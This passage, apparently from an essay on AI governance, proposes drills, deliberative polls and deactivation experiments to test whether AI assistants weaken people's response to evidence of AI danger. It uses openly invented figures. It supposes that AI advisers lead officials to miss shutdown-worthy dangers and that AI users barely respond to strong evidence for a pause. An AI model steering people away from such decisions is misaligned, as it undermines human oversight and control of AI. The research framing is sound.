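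Most drills skip the choosing step, because someone has already decided to hold the drill and told everyone what to do. To include it, organisers could give officials a series of realistic files without saying which ones describe a real danger. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) offers a useful standard, although it applies the standard to systems in which people and AI work together. Such a system should track people's moral reasons as the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature, rising when the room gets warmer and staying still when only the humidity changes.

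Officials' decisions should likewise depend on the danger, not on irrelevant details. In an invented example, officials working without AI order a shutdown in 18 of 20 dangerous cases and 2 of 20 harmless ones, while officials with an AI adviser order one in 6 of the dangerous cases and 1 of the harmless ones. If the organisers assigned officials to the two groups at random, the adviser has probably prevented one false alarm and caused officials to miss about twelve dangers. But officials who know a case is an exercise face no lobbyists or angry users, so the results would probably overstate how readily they would act in a real case.

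### Deliberation without AI

The wider public could take a similar test. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss an issue, question experts and answer the survey again. Organisers could hold such a poll on AI policy without AI, using human moderators and human-written briefing papers. A second group could do the same while using their AI assistants as usual.

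A simple comparison of the two groups' opinions would be hard to interpret. If the group without AI favored restrictions more, AI might have misled the other group or corrected its mistakes. If both groups held the same opinions, AI might have no influence, or an influence too deep to undo in a weekend.

To test the choosing conditional, organisers would also have to vary the evidence. They could show half of each group weak evidence that AI is dangerous and the other half strong evidence. In these invented results, the figures are the percentages who support a pause:

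| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| With AI as usual | 45 | 50 | 5 |

An ordinary poll, taken while the evidence was weak, would find a gap of only 5 points between the groups. The larger effect is that people using AI barely respond to stronger evidence. Organisers could measure this without inventing an accident. They could take real test results that most people have not seen and show some participants more of them than others.

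A small response would not prove that AI had blocked the choice, because the assistants might have pointed out real weaknesses in the strong evidence. Organisers could check this by including a claim that independent experts had already confirmed and seeing whether the assistants' users accepted it. Even a large response would show only what a few hundred people would support after a weekend of careful discussion. Most voters would not take part in such a discussion, and a legislature would still have to act on what they wanted.

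### Comparison groups

A weekend may be too short to reverse habits that people have formed over years. Researchers could pay a random group to give up AI assistants for longer. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news than the comparison group, and their political views became less polarised. An AI version might have similarly mixed results, so researchers should decide in advance which changes would count as better judgment.

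Such an experiment could also help distinguish a masked ability from a lost one. If, soon after giving up their assistants, people responded to evidence as readily as those who had never used one, AI had probably only masked their ability. If they still did not do so after several months, they might have lost it. For this comparison, the two groups would have to be otherwise similar, which is unlikely because people who avoid AI often differ from its users in age, work and opinions.

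Comparing whole towns would also capture the influence that people who use AI have on one another. A government introducing an AI service in schools or public offices could randomly choose which towns get it first, and test how officials and residents in each town respond to evidence. National newspapers and politicians who use AI would still reach every town, so the comparison would miss any influence that came through them.

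These comparisons will become harder as fewer people can work, learn or follow the news without AI. Researchers can survey people now about how they would respond to accidents of different sizes, and repeat the same questions every year. A government that starts these surveys only after it suspects a problem will have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones.
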